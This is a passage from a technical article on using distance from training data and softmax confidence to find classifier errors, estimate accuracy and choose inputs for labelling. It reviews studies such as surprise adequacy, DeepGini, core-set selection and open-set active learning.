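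Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the Gaussian cut these false alarms to 7.6% without lowering average detection. This fix takes little work once somebody has noticed the problem and checked the conversations. Other harmless new inputs, such as another language or file format, may each need the same fix.

### How OOD benchmarks overstate the value of distance

Feng and colleagues' seven unfamiliar test sets contain only unsafe conversations, so a detector gets credit for every conversation it flags in them. Only the Swahili set shows the downside of flagging unfamiliar conversations. Standard OOD benchmarks that use new classes have the same problem. The classifier gets every unfamiliar image in them wrong, so they can't penalise a detector for rejecting unfamiliar images that the classifier gets right.

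Their balanced mix of inputs also inflates the error AUROC, just as it inflated the share of errors caught in the earlier example of a perfect detector. If the classifier is wrong on every input from a new class, all its right predictions are on familiar inputs. The error AUROC is then roughly

$$A_{\text{error}} = \pi A_{\text{OOD}} + (1-\pi) A_{\text{familiar}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of all errors that come from new classes, $A_{\text{OOD}}$ is the OOD AUROC, and $A_{\text{familiar}}$ is the error AUROC on familiar inputs alone. Take a distance score with an excellent OOD AUROC of 0.95 that can't find errors on familiar inputs at all, so that $A_{\text{familiar}}$ is 0.5. As in that example, the classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs. How well the score finds errors depends almost entirely on how common new classes are:

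| Inputs from new classes | Share of errors from new classes | Error AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.93 |
| 10% | 69% | 0.81 |
| 1% | 17% | 0.58 |

The OOD AUROC is 0.95 in every row. A developer who expects new classes to make up 1% of inputs would gain more from a score that detects errors on familiar data, and softmax confidence usually does that better than distance.

A developer can correct much of the overstatement by changing the test data, although Li and colleagues argue that OOD detectors measure the wrong thing in the first place. Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar inputs in tests of error detection, which they say researchers rarely do. The test set should contain familiar inputs, new classes and harmless changes in roughly the proportions expected in use. If those proportions are unknown, the developer can report the error AUROC for several plausible mixes,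 as in the table above.

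## Ranking inputs to find the classifier's errors

If a team can label 200 of the week's 10,000 inputs, the best ones to choose depend on whether it wants to find and correct mistakes, estimate the classifier's accuracy, or collect training data for the next model. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines finding errors as choosing the inputs on which the classifier's accuracy is lowest, and estimating accuracy as choosing inputs on which its accuracy is closest to its accuracy on the full set. A selection of 200 misclassified inputs would be ideal for finding errors but would give an accuracy estimate of zero. Choosing training data by distance raises other difficulties, because distant inputs may be outliers or near-copies of one another.

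Software testers have worked mostly on finding errors. They rank unlabelled inputs by some score and label from the top until the budget runs out.

### Skipping labels on familiar road scenes

The 2018 paper that introduced surprise adequacy proposed it for judging test sets. The researchers wanted a test set to contain inputs at many levels of surprise, so they divided the range of scores into equal buckets and called the number of buckets the test set filled its surprise coverage. But the scores also rate individual inputs, and other researchers soon used them for that. By January 2021, Weiss and colleagues had found 15 papers with experiments that used surprise adequacy, for purposes such as choosing test inputs and calibrating confidence.

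One of the papers came from a project with the carmaker Hyundai. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, studied a network that assigns every pixel of a road scene to a class such as road surface, lane line or vehicle. To label an image, a person has to colour in each region by hand. At the prices Google Cloud then published, with three people labelling each image, one second of video would have cost roughly $300 to $600. The team wanted to know whether people could skip the images closest to the training data. They:

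1. took 10,000 training images and sampled 100 pixels of each class present in each image;
2. kept 10,000 of the resulting feature vectors for each class, and computed their mean and covariance;
3. sampled 1,000 pixels of each predicted class in every new image, and averaged their Mahalanobis distances from the class mean;
4. compared this average with the quality of the network's output for that class.

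They measured quality by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and correct regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. If the network marks 80 pixels as vehicle, the correct region has 100, and 60 are in both, the IoU is 60/120, or 0.5.

On 2,186 test images, greater distance went with lower quality. These are the rank correlations between distance and IoU, along with those for the slower kernel density score:

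| Class | Images | Mahalanobis distance | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road surface | 2,186 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Road markings | 1,022 | −0.61 | −0.59 |
| Vehicles | 972 | −0.56 | −0.64 |
| Lane lines | 2,169 | −0.46 | −0.50 |
| Void | 1,058 | −0.22 | −0.21 |

The "void" class covered everything outside the road, so its pixels had little in common and the team expected a weak result. Mahalanobis distance gave similar correlations to kernel density and was over 200 times faster, at about 55,000 pixels per second. The images farthest from the training data tended to show complex shadows, several vehicles, or strong headlights at night, while the closest showed mostly empty road.

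The team then simulated skipping the closest images and accepting the network's output as correct. With a quality threshold of 0.5, they could skip up to half the images, and fewer than 5% of those skipped fell below the threshold for vehicles, lane lines or road markings. Stricter thresholds gave higher failure rates. When they skipped 40% of the images, the average IoU for vehicles in the skipped images was almost 0.9.

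This is a useful saving, but the study doesn't show how much of it came from distance. Kim and colleagues don't report a failure rate for images skipped at random or a softmax baseline, although the network computes softmax probabilities for each pixel. They also needed the labels of the skipped images to learn that the failure rate was below 5%. Another team would have to label a pilot set to find out how many of its images it could skip.

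The researchers also tested whether distant images make better training data. They trained a network on 16,750 images from a second collection, then retrained it with extra images of vehicles. They drew the extra images from the most distant 30%, from the closest 30%, or at random. The IoU for vehicle bodies was 0.383 before the addition and rose to these values:

| Images added | Most distant | Closest | Random |
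|---|---|---|---|
| 1,675 | 0.433 | 0.431 | 0.425 |
| 3,375 | 0.425 | 0.440 | 0.427 |
| 5,025 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.442 |

Each way of choosing images gave the best result once. The team cautiously suggests that distant images help most when only a small number are added, but each figure comes from a single training run, and the advantage over random images in the first row is only 0.008. Adding vehicle images at all had a much larger effect than the choice of which ones to add.

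### Comparing distance with softmax confidence

The missing softmax baseline matters because an early comparison had found little difference between softmax scores and distance. In *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019) trained four classifiers on MNIST digits and tested them on EMNIST, a later collection of handwritten characters. They ranked the test digits by the entropy of the softmax probabilities and by distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA), the ratio score described earlier. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking, entropy scored between 87.9 and 94.8, and DSA came within about half a point of it for every classifier.

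Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, ran a much larger test. They trained 100 networks for each of four tasks. Their starting point was DeepGini, a score that other software testers had proposed in 2020. If $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class $k$,

$$\text{DeepGini} = 1 - \sum_{k} p_k^2$$

Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give a score of 0.04, and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5. Inputs with high scores go first.

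They measured each ranking by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). If the $M$ errors among $N$ inputs appear at positions $t_1, \dots, t_M$ of the ranking,

$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{t_1 + \dots + t_M}{NM} + \frac{1}{2N}$$

Suppose a classifier gets 2 of 10 inputs wrong. If the ranking places those two first and fourth, the APFD is 80%, and if it places them first and second, the APFD is 90%, the highest possible here. Random order gives 50% on average. For a classifier with accuracy $a$ and a score with error AUROC $A$, APFD equals $\tfrac{1}{2} + a(A - \tfrac{1}{2})$, so lower accuracy brings APFD closer to 50%.

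Weiss and Tonella's corrupted test sets each combine the ordinary inputs with an equal number of altered ones, such as blurred images or film reviews with typing errors. The average APFDs were:

| Test set | Softmax confidence | DeepGini | DSA | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 98.2% | 92.5% | 89.9% |
| MNIST, corrupted | 88.1% | 87.8% | 69.7% | 68.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.4% | 86.4% | 76.7% | 64.3% |
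| Fashion-MNIST, corrupted | 72.3% | 72.4% | 71.5% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.8% | 70.9% | 61.2% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 68.8% | 68.9% | 57.9% | 53.0% |
| IMDb film reviews | 73.5% | 73.5% | 66.2% | 65.8% |
| IMDb film reviews, corrupted | 68.9% | 68.9% | 65.2% | 64.1% |

Softmax confidence beat both distance scores on every test set, though only narrowly on corrupted Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs. On corrupted CIFAR-10, where the networks were about 65% accurate, the APFDs of 68.8% and 57.9% correspond to AUROCs of about 0.79 and 0.62 for detecting errors.

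DeepGini did no better than plain softmax confidence, and the differences between the scores that use softmax probabilities were not statistically significant. DeepGini and softmax confidence necessarily ranked the film reviews in the same order, because with two classes DeepGini equals $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the confidence.

Ranking an MNIST test set took about 1 second with softmax confidence and 1,060 seconds with DSA, which compared 1,600 activations per image with those of 60,000 training images. Mahalanobis distance took 60 seconds on MNIST and 3 seconds on the film reviews, where softmax confidence also took 3 seconds. Distance methods are therefore not always slow.

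Earlier tests often used adversarial images, which an algorithm alters just enough to cause a mistake. Weiss and Tonella argue that such images unfairly favour softmax scores, because the smallest change that gives a wrong class the highest probability usually leaves the right class with a high probability too. DeepGini's APFD on MNIST was above 98% in the original adversarial tests and 87.8% with corrupted images. Softmax scores still performed best without the adversarial images.

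Distance did better when the team used the rankings to choose training data for the film-review networks. On corrupted reviews, accuracy was 0.48 percentage points higher after retraining on inputs chosen using DSA than after retraining on random ones. The gain was 0.47 points for Mahalanobis distance, 0.38 for softmax confidence and 0.37 for DeepGini. Something about text or this kind of corruption may explain the advantage of distance, but it is only a tenth of a point, and on ordinary reviews softmax confidence gave the largest gain of these four scores. Across all the retraining tests, DSA and the simple softmax scores did not differ significantly.

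### Why softmax confidence can find more errors

Softmax confidence can be better than a distance score at finding errors, because a score that recognises altered images well may still be poor at picking out the misclassified ones. In the tests of Weiss and colleagues, DSA separated corrupted digits from ordinary ones with an OOD AUROC of 0.84. But the accuracies that Weiss and Tonella report imply that their MNIST networks classified about 88% of corrupted digits correctly. A score that puts all the corrupted digits at the top of the list therefore puts many correct predictions there too.

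The same accuracies make it possible to work out how far familiarity alone could go. Imagine a perfect detector of corruption that ranks every altered input above every ordinary one but otherwise orders them at random. If a share $s$ of all errors falls on altered inputs, its APFD is about $0.25 + 0.5s$:

| Task | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy on altered inputs | APFD of a perfect corruption detector | APFD of DSA | APFD of softmax confidence |
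|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 88% | 72% | 70% | 88% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 54% | 66% | 71% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69% | 60% | 53% | 58% | 69% |
| Film reviews | 84% | 77% | 54% | 65% | 69% |

On CIFAR-10, ranking inputs with a perfect detector of altered images would hardly beat random order, because the networks made 44% of their errors on unaltered images. DSA beats such a detector on three of the four tasks, probably because its ratio also responds to nearby class boundaries. It came closest to matching softmax confidence on Fashion-MNIST, where corruption did the most damage.

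In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two signs of a likely error, ambiguity and atypicality. An ambiguous input lies between two classes, while an atypical one lies far from the training examples of its predicted class, even if no other class is closer. They classify the gap between the two highest softmax probabilities as a measure of ambiguity and softmax confidence as a measure of atypicality, although the two measures gave almost the same results in their tests. A score that measures only one of the two signs can miss errors that the other would catch.

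Their method measures both, using the distance to a near neighbour within each class. The ambiguity score compares the predicted class with its strongest rival, much as the trust score does, and also allows for how common each class is. The atypicality score uses the predicted class alone. After taking logarithms and rescaling both to run from 0 to 1, they rank inputs by

$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{ambiguity} + \lambda\,\text{atypicality}$$

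The ranking was usually best at a value of $\lambda$ between the extremes. Using labelled data held out from training, the team chose $\lambda = 0.2$, which gives ambiguity four times the weight of atypicality. For the task with 100 classes and few examples of each, the same procedure gave 0.01, which leaves atypicality with almost no weight.

The combined score had a higher APFD than softmax confidence in all 18 tests, which covered four image tasks and two text tasks. The average gain was 2.4 percentage points on ordinary data, 1.5 on corrupted data and 6.7 on mixtures with adversarial inputs. Only part of this gain comes from adding atypicality, because the ambiguity score also replaces the softmax probabilities with distances to labelled neighbours. The method took 11 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with a few hundredths of a second for softmax confidence.

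The same study ranked inputs by surprise coverage, which favours inputs that fill an empty bucket, whether they are close or distant. Its APFDs for surprise scores, mostly near 50%, therefore understate how well the scores can find errors. Weiss and Tonella found that DSA had an APFD of about 65% on ordinary MNIST digits when they ranked by coverage and 92.5% when they ranked by the score itself. The score itself is the better choice for a team looking for errors.

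Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, use a method other than distance to look for the confident mistakes that softmax confidence puts near the bottom of the list. They compare the final network's predictions with those of 30 copies saved during training. An input ranks higher if the copies disagree with the final network, or if the final network's top two probabilities are close. This method requires no training data, but it works only if the copies were kept.

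### A 2026 comparison that favours surprise adequacy

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. They tested 15 methods of choosing inputs on handwritten digits, film reviews, Android apps (harmless or malicious) and the prediction of steering angles. The study covers 1,640 scenarios, drawn from 30 combinations of data and network, label budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and several measures of success. In each shifted test set, half the inputs were ordinary and half were shifted.

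DSA was in the best statistical group for finding errors in 21 of the 22 classification settings. Averaged over the four budgets, these shares of the chosen inputs turned out to be errors:

| Shift | DSA | DeepGini | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 46% | 8% |
| Corruption | 94% | 55% | 20% |
| Adversarial changes | 99% | 59% | 30% |
| Data from another source | 86% | 51% | 12% |
| Newer Android apps | 98% | 41% | 3% |
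| Different mix of classes | 78% | 36% | 9% |
| All settings | 84% | 47% | 12% |

DSA comes first in every row, but the rows use different tasks and networks, so they can't be compared to find which shift is hardest. The kernel density version of surprise adequacy was much less reliable. With an average budget of 125, it found 72 errors among corrupted film reviews, compared with 35 for random choice, but only 8 among adversarially altered reviews, compared with 39 for random choice. On ordinary reviews it did worse than random choice for all four networks.

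The conflict with Weiss and Tonella may come partly from the use of different measures. APFD depends on the position of every error in the list, while Zhang and colleagues looked only at the top of the list, usually the first 50 to 200 inputs and, in an extra test on film reviews, up to 1,000. One of their networks misclassified about 3,100 of 25,000 reviews. Suppose a score put 800 of those errors among the first 1,000 reviews and ordered the rest at random. Its APFD would be only 61%, although people labeling the first 1,000 reviews would find that the network had misclassified 80% of them. A team with a small budget cares mainly about the top of the list, so it should compare scores at the budget it has.

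Even so, the results for DSA look almost too good. The film reviews have only two classes, and a classifier should misclassify about half the inputs that lie exactly on the boundary between them. DeepGini's results fit this, as 48% to 55% of the ordinary reviews it chose were errors, depending on the network. For DSA, 93% to 99% were errors. If that held in practice, a team could reverse the classifier's answers on those reviews without labelling any, and be right more than 90% of the time.

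Zhang and colleagues attribute DSA's success to its sensitivity to class boundaries, but closeness to a boundary cannot by itself explain error rates far above 50%. The features may have contained information that the output layer didn't use, or the calculation may have used the correct labels. A team should reproduce this result with its own classifier before relying on it.

Many of the errors may also have had the same cause. The researchers grouped misclassified inputs with similar features into clusters and treated each cluster as one fault. To check this, they retrained networks on most of one cluster. For film reviews, this corrected 79% of that cluster's remaining errors but only 16% of those in other clusters. With one film-review network, DSA's selection contained about 119 errors from two or three clusters, while a random selection contained 18 errors from about four. DSA's list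 is more useful if people need to correct each wrong answer, but the 18 random errors were at least as informative about the kinds of mistake the classifier makes.

DSA did poorly at the other two purposes. Accuracy estimates from its choices were wrong by 73 percentage points on average, the worst result of the 15 methods. Its choices were also the worst for retraining, lowering accuracy by 0.3 points on average, while DeepGini's raised it by 3.6. Much of that loss comes from two settings with newer Android apps, where accuracy fell by 23 and 28 points. For the Android tasks, the researchers retrained on the chosen apps alone, and the classifier had misclassified nearly all the apps that DSA chose in those two settings. Without those settings, DSA's choices raised accuracy by about 2 points on average, still less than DeepGini's.

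### Estimating accuracy from selected labels

Inputs chosen by a method that is good at finding errors give a poor estimate of overall accuracy. On the Android apps from 2019, the classifier was right 96% of the time, but it got every app that DSA chose wrong, so the estimated accuracy was 0%. Estimates from DeepGini's choices were off by 36 percentage points on average across the classification settings. Random choice was off by only 2.0 points on average, less than any other method, including four designed to estimate accuracy. However, one of those four did best when only the mix of classes had changed.

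Zhang and colleagues computed each estimate directly from the accuracy on the chosen inputs. It is possible to correct for a preference for distant inputs, provided the team knows how likely each input was to be chosen. Suppose a team divides 10,000 inputs into the 1,000 farthest from the training data and the other 9,000, then labels a random 100 from each group:

| Group | Inputs | Labelled | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
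|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 400 |
| Others | 9,000 | 100 | 4 | 360 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 44 | 760 |

The raw error rate among the labels is 44/200, or 22%. This is far too high, because half the labels come from a group that makes up only a tenth of the inputs. Each labelled input in the first group stands for 10 inputs, and each one in the second stands for 90. The weighted estimate is

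$$\frac{40 \times 10 + 4 \times 90}{10{,}000} = 7.6\%$$

More generally, if input $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ of being labelled and $e_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the estimated error rate is the sum of $e_i/\pi_i$ over the labelled inputs, divided by the total number of inputs. The formula requires every input to have some chance of selection. If the team had spent all 200 labels on the farthest group, it would have found about 80 errors but learned nothing about the other 9,000 inputs. The overall error rate could then have been anything from 4% to 94%.

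Weighting removes the bias from the 7.6% estimate, but the standard error is still about 1.8 percentage points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the larger group, where the team found only four errors and each adds 0.9 points to the estimate. An ordinary random sample of 200 from all 10,000 inputs would have been about as precise (1.9 points). The most precise estimate would come from labeling about 43 distant inputs and 157 others, which reduces the standard error to 1.6 points. But the team would then find only about 24 errors instead of 44, so even with correct weights, it has to choose between a more precise estimate and finding more errors.

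The table also shows why a team shouldn't ignore low-ranking inputs. A label in the farthest group is ten times as likely to reveal an error as a label among the other inputs, but those other inputs still contain 360 of the estimated 760 errors, or 47%. If Hyundai's engineers had skipped the closest half of their images and counted them all as correct, and 5% of those images were below the quality threshold, the overall failure rate would have been 2.5 points higher than their records showed. If that rate had risen to 20% after a change of camera, the records would not have shown the increase.

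A random sample must therefore accompany the ranked one. It is simplest to draw the random sample from all the inputs before ranking them, use it alone to estimate accuracy, and use the remaining labels on the inputs at the top of the ranking. With an error rate near 8%, a random sample of 100 gives a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, and halving that takes 400. Random labels collected over several weeks also provide a fair test of the ranking, because they show how often the classifier is wrong at every distance, including on inputs ranked too low to be labeled otherwise.

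## Choosing labels that improve the next model

Distance from the training data is not, by itself, a good guide to which inputs to label for retraining a classifier. In the Hyundai project, the most distant images were no better for retraining than random ones. In the 2026 comparison, the inputs selected by distance-based surprise adequacy exposed the most errors but made the worst training data. Active learning, the study of which examples a model should learn from next, offers several explanations.

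A distant input may be corrupt, like a frame of static from a broken sensor, which is far from everything but contains nothing to learn. It may be irrelevant, like a photographed receipt sent to a classifier of animals. It may be unlearnable, because it lacks the information needed for the right answer or requires an ability the network doesn't have. Or it may be nearly identical to another distant input. A video camera records dozens of frames a second, so if one frame is far from the training data, the frames around it are too, and labelling a second one adds almost nothing.

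### Core-set selection

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed a remedy for near-copies. They choose a batch of inputs so that every input in the pool lies close to some labelled one. The quantity to minimise is the covering radius, the largest distance from any input to its nearest labelled neighbour:

$$\delta = \max_i \min_{j \in \text{labelled}} \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert$$

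Finding the best possible batch is computationally hard, but a simple greedy method gives a radius at most twice the best one:

1. For every input in the pool, find the distance to the nearest labelled example.
2. Choose the input with the largest distance and treat it as labelled, although nobody has labelled it yet.
3. Recompute the distances, since some inputs are now close to the one just chosen.
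4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch is full, then send the batch to people.

Without step 3, this would be an ordinary ranking by nearest-neighbour distance.

Suppose people can label only five frames for a road-scene classifier. The pool they choose from contains five consecutive frames from a faulty camera, one frame from each of four other unfamiliar situations, and 500 frames of ordinary streets. Each unfamiliar situation differs from the training data in its own direction.

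| Situation | Frames | Distance from training data | Labels under distance ranking | Labels under core-set selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera fault | 5 | 10.0 to 10.4 | 5 | 1 |
| Snow | 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Rain at night | 1 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Tunnel | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Roadworks | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary streets | 500 | Under 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods first pick the faulty frame at distance 10.4. Core-set selection then recomputes the distances, and the other four faulty frames drop to 0.4 or less, so it picks a snow frame next. After five labels, the covering radius is below 1 under core-set selection but still 8 under distance ranking, because none of the frames labelled under distance ranking are near the snow frames.

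The reason for caring about the radius is a bound on the network's average loss over the whole pool. Take an unlabelled input within $\delta$ of a labelled one that the network has fitted perfectly. The loss can rise between the two points because the network's output changes, which adds at most $\lambda_l \delta$, where $\lambda_l$ is the most the loss can change per unit of distance. The correct class may also differ. If each class probability changes by at most $\lambda_\eta$ per unit of distance, and no loss exceeds $L$, then $C$ classes add at most $\lambda_\eta L C \delta$. For a pool of $n$ inputs, the average loss is therefore, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, no more than

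$$\delta(\lambda_l + \lambda_\eta L C) + \sqrt{\frac{L^2 \ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

A new label lowers the bound only if it reduces $\delta$, because the number of labels does not appear in the bound. Labeling a second frame of the same fault does not reduce $\delta$.

This is another form of the earlier smoothness argument, and it has the same weakness, that the constants can be enormous. For the squared-error type of loss that Sener and Savarese analyse, $\lambda_l$ contains a factor of $\alpha^m$, where $m$ is the number of layers and $\alpha$ limits the total weight entering each unit. With 16 layers and $\alpha = 2$, that factor is 65,536. Their theorem also concerns distances between inputs, but in their experiments they measure distance in the last hidden layer and train with a different loss. The bound motivates the method but is little help in predicting how accurate a real network will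 be.

The experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers, core-set selection gave higher accuracy than random choice and every other method tested. Random choice beat the methods that pick uncertain images, including a version that used the true labels to favour images with a high loss. Sener and Savarese attribute this to redundancy within batches, and a plot of the chosen images shows that the version using true labels chose none from large parts of the feature space. Core-set selection had a smaller advantage on CIFAR-100, which they attribute to the factor $C$ in the bound. The greedy method is also fast, taking 104 seconds to compute the distances and another 2 seconds to choose 5,000 images.

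Core-set selection still used one of the five labels on the camera fault. If the fault had filled the frames with random static, each frame might have been as far from the others as from the training data, and the method would have used all five labels on them. The covering radius depends on the most isolated input, so the method selects scattered junk for labeling. Sener and Savarese therefore let it leave a few inputs uncovered, but only one in 10,000.

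### When a quarter of the pool is unlearnable

That allowance is far too small for some datasets. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight ways of choosing examples to label, including core-set selection, on networks that answer questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, the methods generally did no better than random choice and sometimes did worse.

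To find out why, the researchers recorded the probability that a network gave each correct answer during training. For 25% to 30% of the examples, this probability was low and barely moved, so the network never learned them. Wrong labels were too rare to explain this failure. When they read 100 such examples from two of the datasets, all belonged to recognisable groups. Some questions required reading text in the picture ("What is the first word on the black car?"), and others required outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning. Some had no single answer, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several things.

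Karamcheti and colleagues call these groups collective outliers. Methods based on uncertainty chose them because the network's predictions for them were uncertain. Core-set selection chose them because they looked different from the labelled examples. The network didn't learn to represent them well, so they still looked different after people had labelled some. All these methods used a large share of their early labels on examples from which the network learned nothing, while random selection chose easy and hard examples in proportion to their numbers in the data.

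Removing the hardest half of the pool made active learning two to three times as label-efficient as random choice. The gain was smaller when the researchers removed only a quarter, and smaller still when they removed a tenth. This is good evidence that the outliers caused the failure, but a team deciding what to label could not do the same, because identifying the outliers required labels for the entire pool. There was also little to gain on one of the larger datasets, where labelling the second half of the pool raised accuracy by only 2%.

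A team can use a weaker version of the same diagnosis after each round of training by looking for labelled examples that the network has failed to learn. It can then stop sending similar examples to people. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest training a separate classifier to recognise such examples. The team would need to recheck that classifier's predictions whenever it changed networks, because a question that requires reading is unlearnable only for a network that can't read.

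### Treating familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement*, tested how the best method for choosing what to label changes with the share of unfamiliar inputs. They used three image datasets and two text datasets, mixed familiar and unfamiliar data in eleven proportions from 0% to 100%, and retrained 71,280 models. No existing selection method was always best. When more than 70% of the new data was unfamiliar, random selection did best.

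Distribution-aware selection first uses a detector to divide new inputs into familiar and unfamiliar ones. It then selects the familiar inputs on which the network is least certain, since these show what the network has not yet learned about data it should handle. It also selects the unfamiliar inputs that best represent their group. Treating the two groups differently makes sense because softmax confidence can be unreliable on unfamiliar data. This also explains why random choice works well, since it produces a representative sample.

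Hu and colleagues report that their method beat the alternatives, in the best case by 30% in accuracy on natural shifts. Much of their unfamiliar data consisted of altered versions of familiar images, which still had a correct class. If most of the unfamiliar inputs had been images with no correct class, such as receipts and static, a representative sample would have consisted mostly of those too.

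In the same experiments, training the network further on the newly labelled data combined with the original training data worked better than training it on the new data alone. Some earlier work had used each approach.

*A Unified Approach Towards Active Learning and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Schmidt, Schenk and colleagues, 2024) introduced SISOM, which uses one score both to choose inputs for labeling and to detect unfamiliar ones. The score is essentially the reciprocal of the trust score, so a high value is a reason to doubt the prediction. SISOM computes it from several layers combined, giving more weight to the units that most influence the prediction. People label the highest-scoring inputs during development, and the system rejects high-scoring inputs as unfamiliar once it is in operation.

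Like the trust score, the ratio doesn't distinguish borderline inputs from very distant ones. This is a drawback in a detector, but it does less harm when choosing inputs to label, because a label might be useful in either case. SISOM also averages the ratio over the labelled data to check how well its features separate the classes. If the average is close to 1, the separation is poor, and SISOM relies on an energy score instead.

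SISOM came first on two of three standard detection benchmarks and second on the other, and it also led on three active-learning benchmarks. However, Schmidt and colleagues tested detection and active learning separately, and their formal setting for active learning assumes that the pool comes from the same distribution as the labelled data. The results therefore don't show how SISOM performs when the pool contains inputs from outside that distribution. The selection rule also scores each input on its own, so five near-identical frames would get near-identical scores.

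### Pools with irrelevant classes

Active learning from a pool that contains junk is called open-set active learning. *SAMOSA* (2025) describes a team that wants to classify $K$ known classes but whose unlabelled pool also includes images from irrelevant classes. In each round, people label $q$ images. Precision is the share of those images that belong to the known classes, and recall is the share of all known-class images that the team has labelled so far. If people label 200 images for the cat-or-dog classifier and only 50 show a cat or a dog, precision is 25%, and the other 150 labels provide no ordinary training examples.

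Selecting images by uncertainty or by distance lowers precision. *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (2026) points out that a network's uncertainty about unknown classes looks just like its uncertainty about hard examples of known ones. *Revisiting Unknowns* (2026) adds that methods that seek novelty in feature space have the same problem. Selecting for precision alone is no better, because the images most certain to show a cat or a dog are those most like the training data, and the model learns the least from them. *Rethinking Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty for Active Open-Set Annotation* (2025) describes how earlier methods tried to balance precision with how much the model learns, for example by learning how much weight to give each.

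*Revisiting Unknowns* proposes doing this in two stages, first assembling a set of candidates that very probably belong to known classes, then picking the most informative among them. The method also keeps the images that people mark as belonging to none of the known classes. It groups them into clusters and trains the network to recognise the clusters along with the known classes. Preserving the differences among the unknown classes helped the network learn the known ones. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a network trained only on its own classes may never learn how they differ from anything else.

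These methods put examples from unfamiliar classes at the back of the labelling queue. That would be a mistake in the malware example, where analysts want to find new families. Distance doesn't measure whether a new class matters, so a person has to decide, and the labelling process needs a way to record the decision.

### The working cycle

In practice, choosing labels is one part of a repeating process:

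1. Fill the queue. Draw a random sample of all inputs first. Then remove near-copies and add a core-set selection from the distant inputs, along with some familiar inputs on which the classifier is unsure.
2. Ask a person for the class of each input, with "none of these" and "cannot tell" among the possible answers.
3. Add the inputs with a known class to the training data. Keep the "none of these" inputs with a short description, and keep the "cannot tell" inputs out of training.
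4. Retrain on the old and new data together.
5. Compare the new model with the old one on a fixed test set of older data, class by class, and on part of the random sample that neither model has trained on.
6. If the new model passes, recompute the features of all the reference data, refit the distance and set a new threshold.
7. Score the remaining queue again, since inputs that were distant for the old model may be close for the new one.

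The extra answers in step 2 keep people from having to give wrong labels, which are particularly harmful because they cause errors that the distance check then misses. If the form offers only "cat" and "dog", a person shown a mouse has to pick one. Suppose they pick "cat". After retraining, the classifier has learned to label mice as cats. The reference data now contain a mouse, so the next one has a small distance and passes without review.

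When enough "none of these" inputs share a description, the team can add a class for them or decide that they are irrelevant and filter them out. Repeated "cannot tell" answers more often indicate a dirty lens or missing information, which more labelling won't fix.

Step 5 guards against catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities while learning new ones. Overall accuracy can hide this, because a large gain on a common class can outweigh a near-total loss on a rare one.

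To set the new threshold in step 6, the team needs held-out familiar inputs, including held-out examples of any class it has added. It should not use the inputs it labelled because they were distant. If a calibration set contains 950 ordinary inputs and 50 from the distant end of the queue, a threshold that flags the farthest 5% flags exactly those 50. It therefore accepts nearly every ordinary input and anything else up to the same distance.

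### A monitor that asks people to name new classes

Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021) built a system that runs much of this cycle automatically and described it in *Into the Unknown*. Their example is a household robot that encounters objects in its new home that were not in its training data. Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues (2023) extended the work in *Into the unknown*.

The monitor groups the training features of each class into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. For an input with features $p$, a cluster centre $c$ and a box that extends $r_i$ from the centre in direction $i$, the distance is

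$$d = \max_i \frac{|c_i - p_i|}{r_i}$$

The monitor uses the nearest cluster of the predicted class and gives a warning when $d$ exceeds a threshold, which starts at 1, the edge of the box. A person then supplies the correct label, and the system's response depends on the answer:

- If the input belongs to a new class, the system stores it. Once it has enough examples, normally 5% of the average size of an original class, it retrains the network with an extra output and fits clusters for the new class.
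- If the network confused two known classes, the system keeps the corrected example, and it retrains when accuracy falls below 95% of the original level.
- If the network was right, the warning was false. When fewer than 90% of warnings are correct, the system recomputes the cluster centres and raises the threshold for that class.

The threshold rises by only part of the amount needed to accept the input. If the old threshold is $t$, the class has $s$ labelled examples and a new class needs $s^*$, the new threshold is

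$$t + (d - t)\,\frac{s^*}{s}$$

With $t = 1$, $d = 1.5$, $s^* = 300$ and $s = 600$, it moves to 1.25. A single odd example has less influence as its class accumulates examples.

Kueffner and colleagues started with networks that knew about half the classes in each of five image datasets, then let the system ask for labels on 5% of the data, or 10% in the case of handwritten letters and digits. Precision here is the share of warnings that were correct:

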